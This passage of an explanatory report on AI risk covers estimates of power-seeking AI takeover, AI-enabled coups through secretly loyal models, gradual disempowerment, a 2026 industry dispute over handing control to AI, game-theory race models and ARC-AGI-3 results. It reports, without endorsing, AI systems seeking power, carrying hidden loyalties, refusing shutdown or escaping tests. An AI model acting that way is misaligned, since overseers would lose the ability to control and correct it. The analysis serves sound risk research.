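| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
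| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

For anyone who now takes the first two premises for granted, the final figure rises to about 10% (the original divided by 52%). Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Christiano's estimates of the probability of an AI takeover are higher still and cover a much shorter period.

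Small changes in the probabilities assigned to the premises change the result substantially. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the result 12%, while lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. It is hard to say whether a premise like the third deserves 40% or 50%, so the result is very uncertain. Reviewers of the report gave overall estimates ranging from far below 1% to above 75%.

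Yudkowsky has argued that breaking a claim into many stages can make it look less likely than it is, partly because people forget to update on the earlier stages. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to keep safe, with even odds, and two premises are each 90% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each premise on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying those chances gives 25%. But if the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to keep safe, which raises the chance of the second to 82% and the chance of both to 41%. A list of stages can also leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Carlsmith's list omits dictators who use obedient AI, for instance, so it cannot give the total risk to social order.

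Multiplying probabilities can also overstate the risk. People often avoid extreme numbers when they have little evidence, and if someone gives 20% to a premise that deserves 2%, the final answer is ten times too high. One premise may also contain several difficult steps. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers everything between a trillion dollars of damage and the defeat of every government, army and rival AI system. Someone who estimated those steps separately might reach a lower figure, though they could make the same mistake of forgetting to update.

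For these reasons, the breakdown is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling the size of the risk. Two people whose totals differ a hundredfold may disagree mostly about whether training can produce acceptable goals, and experiments can provide some evidence about that.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Even obedient AI systems could endanger social order, because the people they obey could use them to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed many people's help, and any of them could refuse, leak the plan or change sides. AI systems could do the same work without that risk. The paper identifies three ways this could help a small group take power.

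- *Loyalty to a leader.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow that person's orders. Nobody would then be in a position to refuse, as the civil servants in Berlin did in 1920.
- *Secret loyalty.* A senior person at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person while they appeared to serve customers. If an army later built its equipment around those models, it could be installing the means of a coup against its own government.
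- *Exclusive access.* A company or government office with a much better AI system than anyone else could run millions of copies to plan strategy, design weapons and find weaknesses in its opponents' computers. A few months' lead would be worth more if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that a few companies could control superintelligence and hold power. In principles that OpenAI published in April 2026, quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, he said a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way would be much better. But wide access to AI would not be enough to produce that future. Even if everyone could use a powerful system, a company that could still change how it behaved would keep most of the power.

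Some people fear a seizure of power even though they do not expect superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people behind the technology. Common Dreams adds that existing AI can support mass surveillance, automated warfare and the manipulation of opinion. These uses could let a ruler govern with fewer informers and censors, but the ruler would still need many soldiers and workers.

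If people used AI to plot a coup, others would probably have AI too. Rival companies, courts, legislators and armed forces could use their own systems to detect and resist the coup. To strengthen these checks, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. Armies also replace equipment slowly, and while people still fly the aircraft and guard the bases, a coup would need many of them to cooperate.

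These checks are strongest when no group is far ahead, and governments would need them in place before AI systems replaced most soldiers and officials. Having an AI system refuse unlawful orders also conflicts with preventing loss of control, because the system has to decide for itself which orders are unlawful. If it judges badly, it may refuse a legitimate order to shut down. A system that always obeys avoids that problem, but it would also obey someone who wanted to overthrow the government.

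### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose their influence without a hostile AI system or a plot. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because these institutions need people to run them. AI that replaced human labour would remove that need. It would also weaken people's deliberate influence, because people without wages have less to spend and a strike achieves nothing if the employer no longer needs the strikers.

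CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary hammer factory. A technology company offers its owner robots that make hammers far faster than the staff can, and AI agents that can run the business side. If competitors accept the offer, an owner who keeps the human staff may go out of business.

Ball takes the example further in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, not OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than competitors in which people work alongside AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happens throughout the economy, he writes, the market may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. He does not claim to know what would follow. People might benefit greatly if the machines valued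 them highly, or they might steadily lose political power as well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, rich companies with few employees could still spend heavily on lobbying, and AI systems could write much of the news that voters read. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to pay taxes.

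Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no such general effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards, which suggests that such institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxes from ordinary people. But even oil states need people to staff their armies and ministries, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if AI did that work too.

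People might keep their formal authority but lose the ability to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. The newsletter essay *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* gives a small example. AES, an American power company, used AI agents to cut an audit from 14 days to one hour, with people still doing part of the work. The essay asks whether someone supervising such a process still exercises judgment or merely approves the result. A faster audit can also be a better one, and people can check samples of the work, but the danger grows if they can no longer tell whether the samples are right.

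Institutions have adapted to large changes before. Industrial countries introduced labour laws, public schools and pensions. Voters could decide to tax AI companies, give everyone a share of the profits or reserve certain decisions for people. They may have plenty of time to do this if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AI's main effects on the economy and society take decades. The newsletter essay also cites Stanford research in which growth accelerates remarkably slowly because the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.

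However, workers won many of the earlier reforms when employers and governments needed their labour. Gradual disempowerment would take that bargaining power away, so people would have to secure new protections before they lost it. They might not recognise the right moment, because the early stages would look like ordinary automation. Competition is another obstacle, because a country that required every company within its borders to keep people in charge might fear falling behind a country without such a rule.

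### The "handover" dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began publicly disputing how much authority to give AI. Ball had used the phrase "silent consensus" for the belief, which he says is common among people who work on AI safety, that human primacy will end. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month, according to Castro. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes the hypothesis as a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control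 To AI'*.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded in a post on X. He argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it. He found it hard to imagine people controlling unlimited recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. Raj reports that Wang urged people not to accept a "handover" of society to AI.

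If experiments hold AI research back, Wang's argument overestimates the speed of progress, as does Christiano's comparison with mathematics. Wang himself lists experiments among the remaining gaps. But his point about control doesn't depend on speed, because if people could not control a vastly more capable system, they would have the same problem whether it arrived in two years or twenty.

Wang was less clear about what companies should do. He said that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Wang defended Meta's record in a separate post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said that the company had delayed its Muse model for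 months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement.

Three days later the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The report cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also listed remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems would lead research and give orders to people. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson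 responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. Letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, for example, could save many lives. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. On recursive self-improvement, he said that "we may want limits" and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* notes that he did not say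 where the line should be. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

The remarks Axios listed do not show that Amodei wants AI to govern people, and its account of employees' opinions relies on unnamed sources. His distinction between governing and performing tasks is reasonable, but gradual disempowerment could still happen one task at a time. A hospital, a bank and a tax office could each have a good reason to automate its work. People might then find that nobody in power needed them, even though no one had proposed that AI should govern. Automated soldiers could take a great deal of bargaining power away from citizens, far more than self-driving cars would.

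In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment. They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI argues that even a system with perfectly acceptable goals could slip out of human control.

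OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. One advantage of perplexity is that it doesn't depend on success at any one task. But two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one had more training as an agent, more access to other computers or a million more copies running. A limit on perplexity alone would also do little to stop a small group from misusing a system that complied with it.

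Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a workable plan for avoiding a handover. He notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also rejected a handover, but Mowshowitz argues that the proposed alternatives are either worse or unstable. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. His conclusion is easier to accept for those who believe that people cannot stay in control of a system far more intelligent than they are, which Wang and Altman now both say may be true. Altman proposes limiting how far AI gets ahead of people, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

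## Models and simulation games of an AI race

Companies and governments can end up taking risks that all of them would rather avoid. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such an agreement is hard to reach.

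Some researchers model an AI race with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their models can show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race, but not how dangerous the actual race is.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model is from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

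A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)·s to it: the chance that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning at that level of safety is worth almost s − Δ. It will accept defeat if

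(1 − e)·s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, because more safety would let another team overtake it and less would add risk for no benefit. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 10%. If enmity is 0.2, the same lead gives a 50% chance, because a less hostile rival has less reason to gamble on overtaking.

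More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At maximum enmity, the leader's safety equals that gap. The average chance of avoiding disaster is then 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With enmity of 0.2, these averages rise to 81% and 61%.

The formula's results for real numbers of competitors mean little, because it assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries. With 72 teams, the formula gives about a 1% chance of avoiding disaster, but most of those programmes have no realistic chance of winning.

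The risk of disaster also depends on how widely the teams' capabilities can vary. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team can make up for the largest possible difference in skill by dropping all its precautions. If the range is four times as wide, dropping precautions matters less, and two bitter enemies have a 77% chance of avoiding disaster instead of 33%. Nobody has measured this range or the level of enmity for AI, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations within the model, not as forecasts.

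### How information about rivals changes the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. The table shows the average chance of avoiding disaster, calculated with their formulas.

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
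| Five teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.2, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 100% | 56% | 81% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 4 | 100% | 92% | 77% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether cutting its precautions would help, so it has less reason to cut them. A team that learns it is weak knows it can probably win only by taking risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from near ties, in which a small cut in safety could decide the race.

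The last row shows why publishing capabilities can make things worse. When each team knows only its own capability, a careless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, which is rare if capabilities vary widely. Near ties are more common, and they can produce a careless winner when capabilities are public, because the teams know how close they are. In the third row, publishing helps because enmity is low, so a modest lead is enough for the leader to be completely safe if both teams can see it.

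The effect of falling behind also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that compete over risky technologies, predicts that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will avoid a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile laggard may take more risk as the gap grows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry that laggards are the dangerous ones, though people playing a simplified race have much less to lose than a company or a state.

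Luck plays no part in the 2013 model, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number they call decisiveness, m. When two states' scores differ by d, the one in front wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m·d)), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718.

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50. If m is infinitely large, the leader's choice is Δ divided by enmity, as in the 2013 model.

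States have less reason to cut safety when luck mostly determines the winner. Luck also changes the effect of information. In one example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Sharing information about capabilities could therefore help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and do harm near the end, when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

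Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But public information sped up a race in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, made it a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later.

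These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose examples that illustrate it and each episode had other causes, such as domestic politics.

### Several winners and different kinds of caution

The 2013 model has one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several AI companies may build similar systems within months of one another, and any of those systems could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's safety also affects the risk. If both states affect the risk equally and enmity is at its maximum, each may choose only half as much safety as before, at least when neither knows its own capability. This is because a state's caution reduces its chance of winning as much as before but removes only half as much of the danger.

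A race with several winners could also be less intense. If second place is still profitable and safe, a company loses less if a rival finishes first, which is equivalent to lower enmity. The value of second place depends largely on whether the leader could use its AI to pull further ahead, as in the runaway acceleration that some economists consider possible.

Caution also doesn't always slow a company down. Training an AI model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and customers will avoid an AI agent that deletes their files. Companies can also split the cost of safety research by sharing it. But some precautions do cause delays, such as testing a model for three extra months or keeping it off the internet. The race model describes those precautions well but overstates how much the others slow a company down.

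Another simplification is that every team knows how risky its choices are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose five companies independently estimate the danger of a new kind of training, and each goes ahead if its estimate is below 1%. A company with an estimate below 1% will go ahead even if the other four think the danger is 5%. More competitors can therefore increase the risk without any ill will between them.

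### Gradual progress and repeated choices

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. If AI progress is gradual, companies can change course many times. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, each of which keeps developing its technology until it decides to stop for good. The chance of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits rises as the leading technology advances. A company that has stopped continues to earn money from the technology it already has.

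When the two companies are level, each weighs the benefit of going a little further against the danger. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, it continues. Once the monthly chance of disaster exceeds 3%, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. If each company can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

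This result offers limited reassurance because the companies count only their own lost profits. A company that risks everything for 3% more profit may also be risking the lives of people who gain nothing from it. Governments would therefore have reason to require an earlier stop, even if the companies coordinated perfectly.

Coordination may fail if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops loses ground while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger keeps growing until the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that with a long enough delay, two companies may both race forever, which makes disaster certain in their model. Both companies also keep going if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. If they trust each other moderately, they might either stop immediately or race to disaster.

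At that intermediate level, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast monitoring solves this problem because the company that stops first loses little.

The companies here learn whether their rivals have stopped, while the teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are, so these results do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones on information. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a data centre is no longer training a frontier model without revealing how good the company's last model was.

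*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay to this kind of model. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so rivals don't see their progress immediately. In the paper's model, a new capability creates no risk until the delay is over. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which could escape a test or damage a company's own computers before anyone outside knew they existed.

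Repeated choices also let companies reward and punish one another. Suppose that in each generation of models, two careful companies earn 3 each and two racing companies earn 1 each. A company that races against a careful rival earns 5. Each company promises to be careful for as long as the other is. A company that breaks the promise earns 2 more now but 2 less in every later generation, because both companies then race. Keeping the promise is the better choice if each generation has more than a 50% chance of being followed by another.

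Companies have more reason to keep agreements when progress is gradual, because they expect to compete in later rounds. A company that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead has no later rounds to worry about, so someone who expects rapid self-improvement has more reason to expect agreements to break down. Risk also accumulates over repeated rounds. A 2% chance of disaster in each of 20 generations gives a 33% chance of at least one, unless people learn enough from small accidents to reduce the risk.

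Timing also affects when regulation helps. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that copy whichever strategies have done well. It compares the conditions under which safe behaviour is best for everyone with those under which it spreads by itself. If careless companies are likely to suffer serious setbacks, safe behaviour spreads without a regulator. If the danger is small, moving quickly may be better for everyone. Regulation is useful between these extremes, where carelessness benefits each company but harms the group.

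In the model, when one company could soon dominate, companies that ignore safety tend to win, which strengthens the case for rules. In a longer race, there is more time for accidents and penalties to set careless companies back, and too much caution can sometimes do society more harm than good. The model does not show which of these situations AI is in today, which depends on how likely accidents are and how soon one company could dominate.

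### Whether racing is rational

People who consider an AI race between countries inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses. But the formula leaves out the risk of disaster, which is the main reason to pause, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that omission.

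*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accounts for the risk of catastrophe but argues that it may not deter countries from racing to build AGI. Suppose each country thinks that AGI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever builds it, and that its rival will certainly build it. Each then faces the same 20% chance whether it wins or loses, so only the prize for winning affects its decision. The risk does affect the decision if a second competitor makes both sides less careful, or if one country's restraint would persuade the other to slow down.

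*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes when two self-interested countries might choose a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 to a country, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a country races, the chance of a safe outcome is 85%. If two equally capable countries both pause, each still has a 50% chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 1 − W/2. A country that races while the other pauses gets at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. Pausing is therefore better when W is 0.2, because it is worth 0.9, but racing becomes tempting when W is 0.8 and pausing is worth only 0.6.

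With these numbers, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if the loser would lose a great deal. Otherwise they face a problem of trust, in which each is willing to pause if it is confident that the other will. Inspections and clear communication may be enough to solve a problem of trust, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty for cheating.

### Staying ahead, sabotage or cooperation

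Some people want a cautious country or company to stay well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a healthy lead over China, partly to have time to make superintelligence safe. The 2013 model gives this view some support. At maximum enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 can be five times as safe as one ahead by 0.1.

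However, the model takes the lead as given and doesn't include how a country gets one. A country that gains time by cutting precautions gives up the safety it wanted the time for. Efforts to hold a rival back could also increase its hostility. If a country doubles its lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 25%. A leader might also use its extra time to build something still more powerful, as many companies would.

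*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits, and that haste leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a related argument that the expected power of superintelligence, which motivates a national race, also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. Losing control of such a powerful technology would also be disastrous, and a government that did control it could become too strong for its own citizens to restrain.

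Those who want their country to keep a lead can reply that a rival may race anyway. This is a serious objection to pausing alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both sides can check. It also matters whether the other government is racing toward superintelligence, because a country that wrongly believes so could start a race itself.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect deterrence to restrain the great powers. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who warned against a "handover" in November 2026. The paper compares the situation to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project. They could begin by secretly disrupting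 its training runs or launching cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres as a last resort.

Rivals would have a reason to do this whether or not they thought the project was safe, because it could endanger everyone if it escaped control and could let its owner dominate its rivals if it didn't. The three authors think this form of deterrence already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they want states to say clearly what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them.

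The nuclear comparison has an important weakness. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and the threat is to retaliate after it. In an AI race, a state would have to act before its rival succeeded, possibly without knowing what a training run would produce. If progress is gradual, no single step may look like a bid for domination, so the rival could keep advancing in small steps. Better algorithms are also harder to detect or destroy than a data centre.

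Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so fear of a rival's new weapon does not always make a state act. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the conflict could escalate if a state did act. But sabotage doesn't have to be certain to deter a government, which might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rival had even a 30% chance of wrecking.

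Sabotage that only delays the leader could make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, if sabotage cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 at maximum enmity, the leader reduces its safety from 30% to 10%. Deterrence helps most if both sides stop well before the dangerous stage, which requires agreed limits and a way to check each other's compliance, much as a treaty would.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

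Models can show what calculating players would do, but real people also bluff, misunderstand one another and hold grudges. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. The sessions ran between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play.

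Players usually divide into four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two political actions, such as offering a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to divide its research effort. All teams choose before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI, and a team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

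When research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They often told governments that safety was important, then neglected it until near the end of the game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, so the outcome depended on whether every one of their systems was safe. This is another reason to doubt models that assume a single winner.

Teams frequently stole AI models or research secrets, which could wipe out a lead late in the game. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and a few sessions ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly, at least one important team usually cheated.

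No team delayed deployment of the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. But some players paused development before reaching that level, and their games often ended better. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between governments, and the facilitators came to think that a promise to respect each state's independence was essential. A state that expected to survive its rival's victory had less reason to attack, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 model.

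The rules explain some of these results. The designers made AI progress fast and set up the game so that companies would get ahead of governments that didn't act early, so it isn't surprising that governments often reacted too late. The teams also had formal victory conditions, and a team that held back on the last turn had no later turn to benefit from its caution. Real companies, by contrast, have customers, courts and future products to think about.

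Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Three of them designed the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and interpreted the results. Facilitators filled in a written record after only 17 of the 43 games, so the conclusions rely partly on memory. Most participants came from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to do so. The facilitators observed that players portraying China tended to take safety seriously and behave more consistently than those portraying the United States. This is evidence of how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government, but little evidence of what that government would do.

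Role-play is good at revealing moves that a simple model leaves out, such as theft, secret cheating and an attack by the side that is losing. It cannot show how often these would happen in a real race, because the players risk nothing and make decisions in an afternoon that governments would debate for years. Twenty attacks in 43 games, for example, would not mean a 47% chance of war.

Games could still provide better evidence about the effects of particular rules. For example, independent teams could randomly assign similar groups of players to versions with and without inspections, then count how many agreements survived in each. The results would still describe only the players' behavior, but the designers' expectations would influence the comparison less.

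## Controlled tests of reasoning and behaviour

Researchers use race models and role-playing games to study the people who build AI. To study AI systems themselves, they set fixed tasks under known conditions, so that others can repeat the results and compare systems. Some of these tests provide evidence about whether AI can reason generally, and others about whether stronger systems behave worse or can do more harm.

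### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

An ARC-AGI-3 task resembles a small puzzle game. The agent sees a coloured grid, takes actions, and has to infer the controls, rules and goal from what changes. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and counting, so knowledge of law or chemistry doesn't help. Earlier versions of the test used fixed puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the interactive version, warns that even carefully designed puzzles can lose their value once developers target them with training data.

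People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Scores depend on efficiency relative to people, so an agent that wins by trying everything scores badly.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by any AI model was 0.50%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which is the software that passes information between a model and a test. The table gives Astra's scores with both harnesses at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

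| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write during the game. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories to fit. With these features, Astra solved nearly all the games and scored 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. Most of its failures with the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had learned. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described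 similar changes for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal set-up. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model, and arguably closer to the human test as well, since people remember their earlier moves without writing them down. Mixing the two causes confusion. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

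With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the position of objects and the order of planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding a path, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

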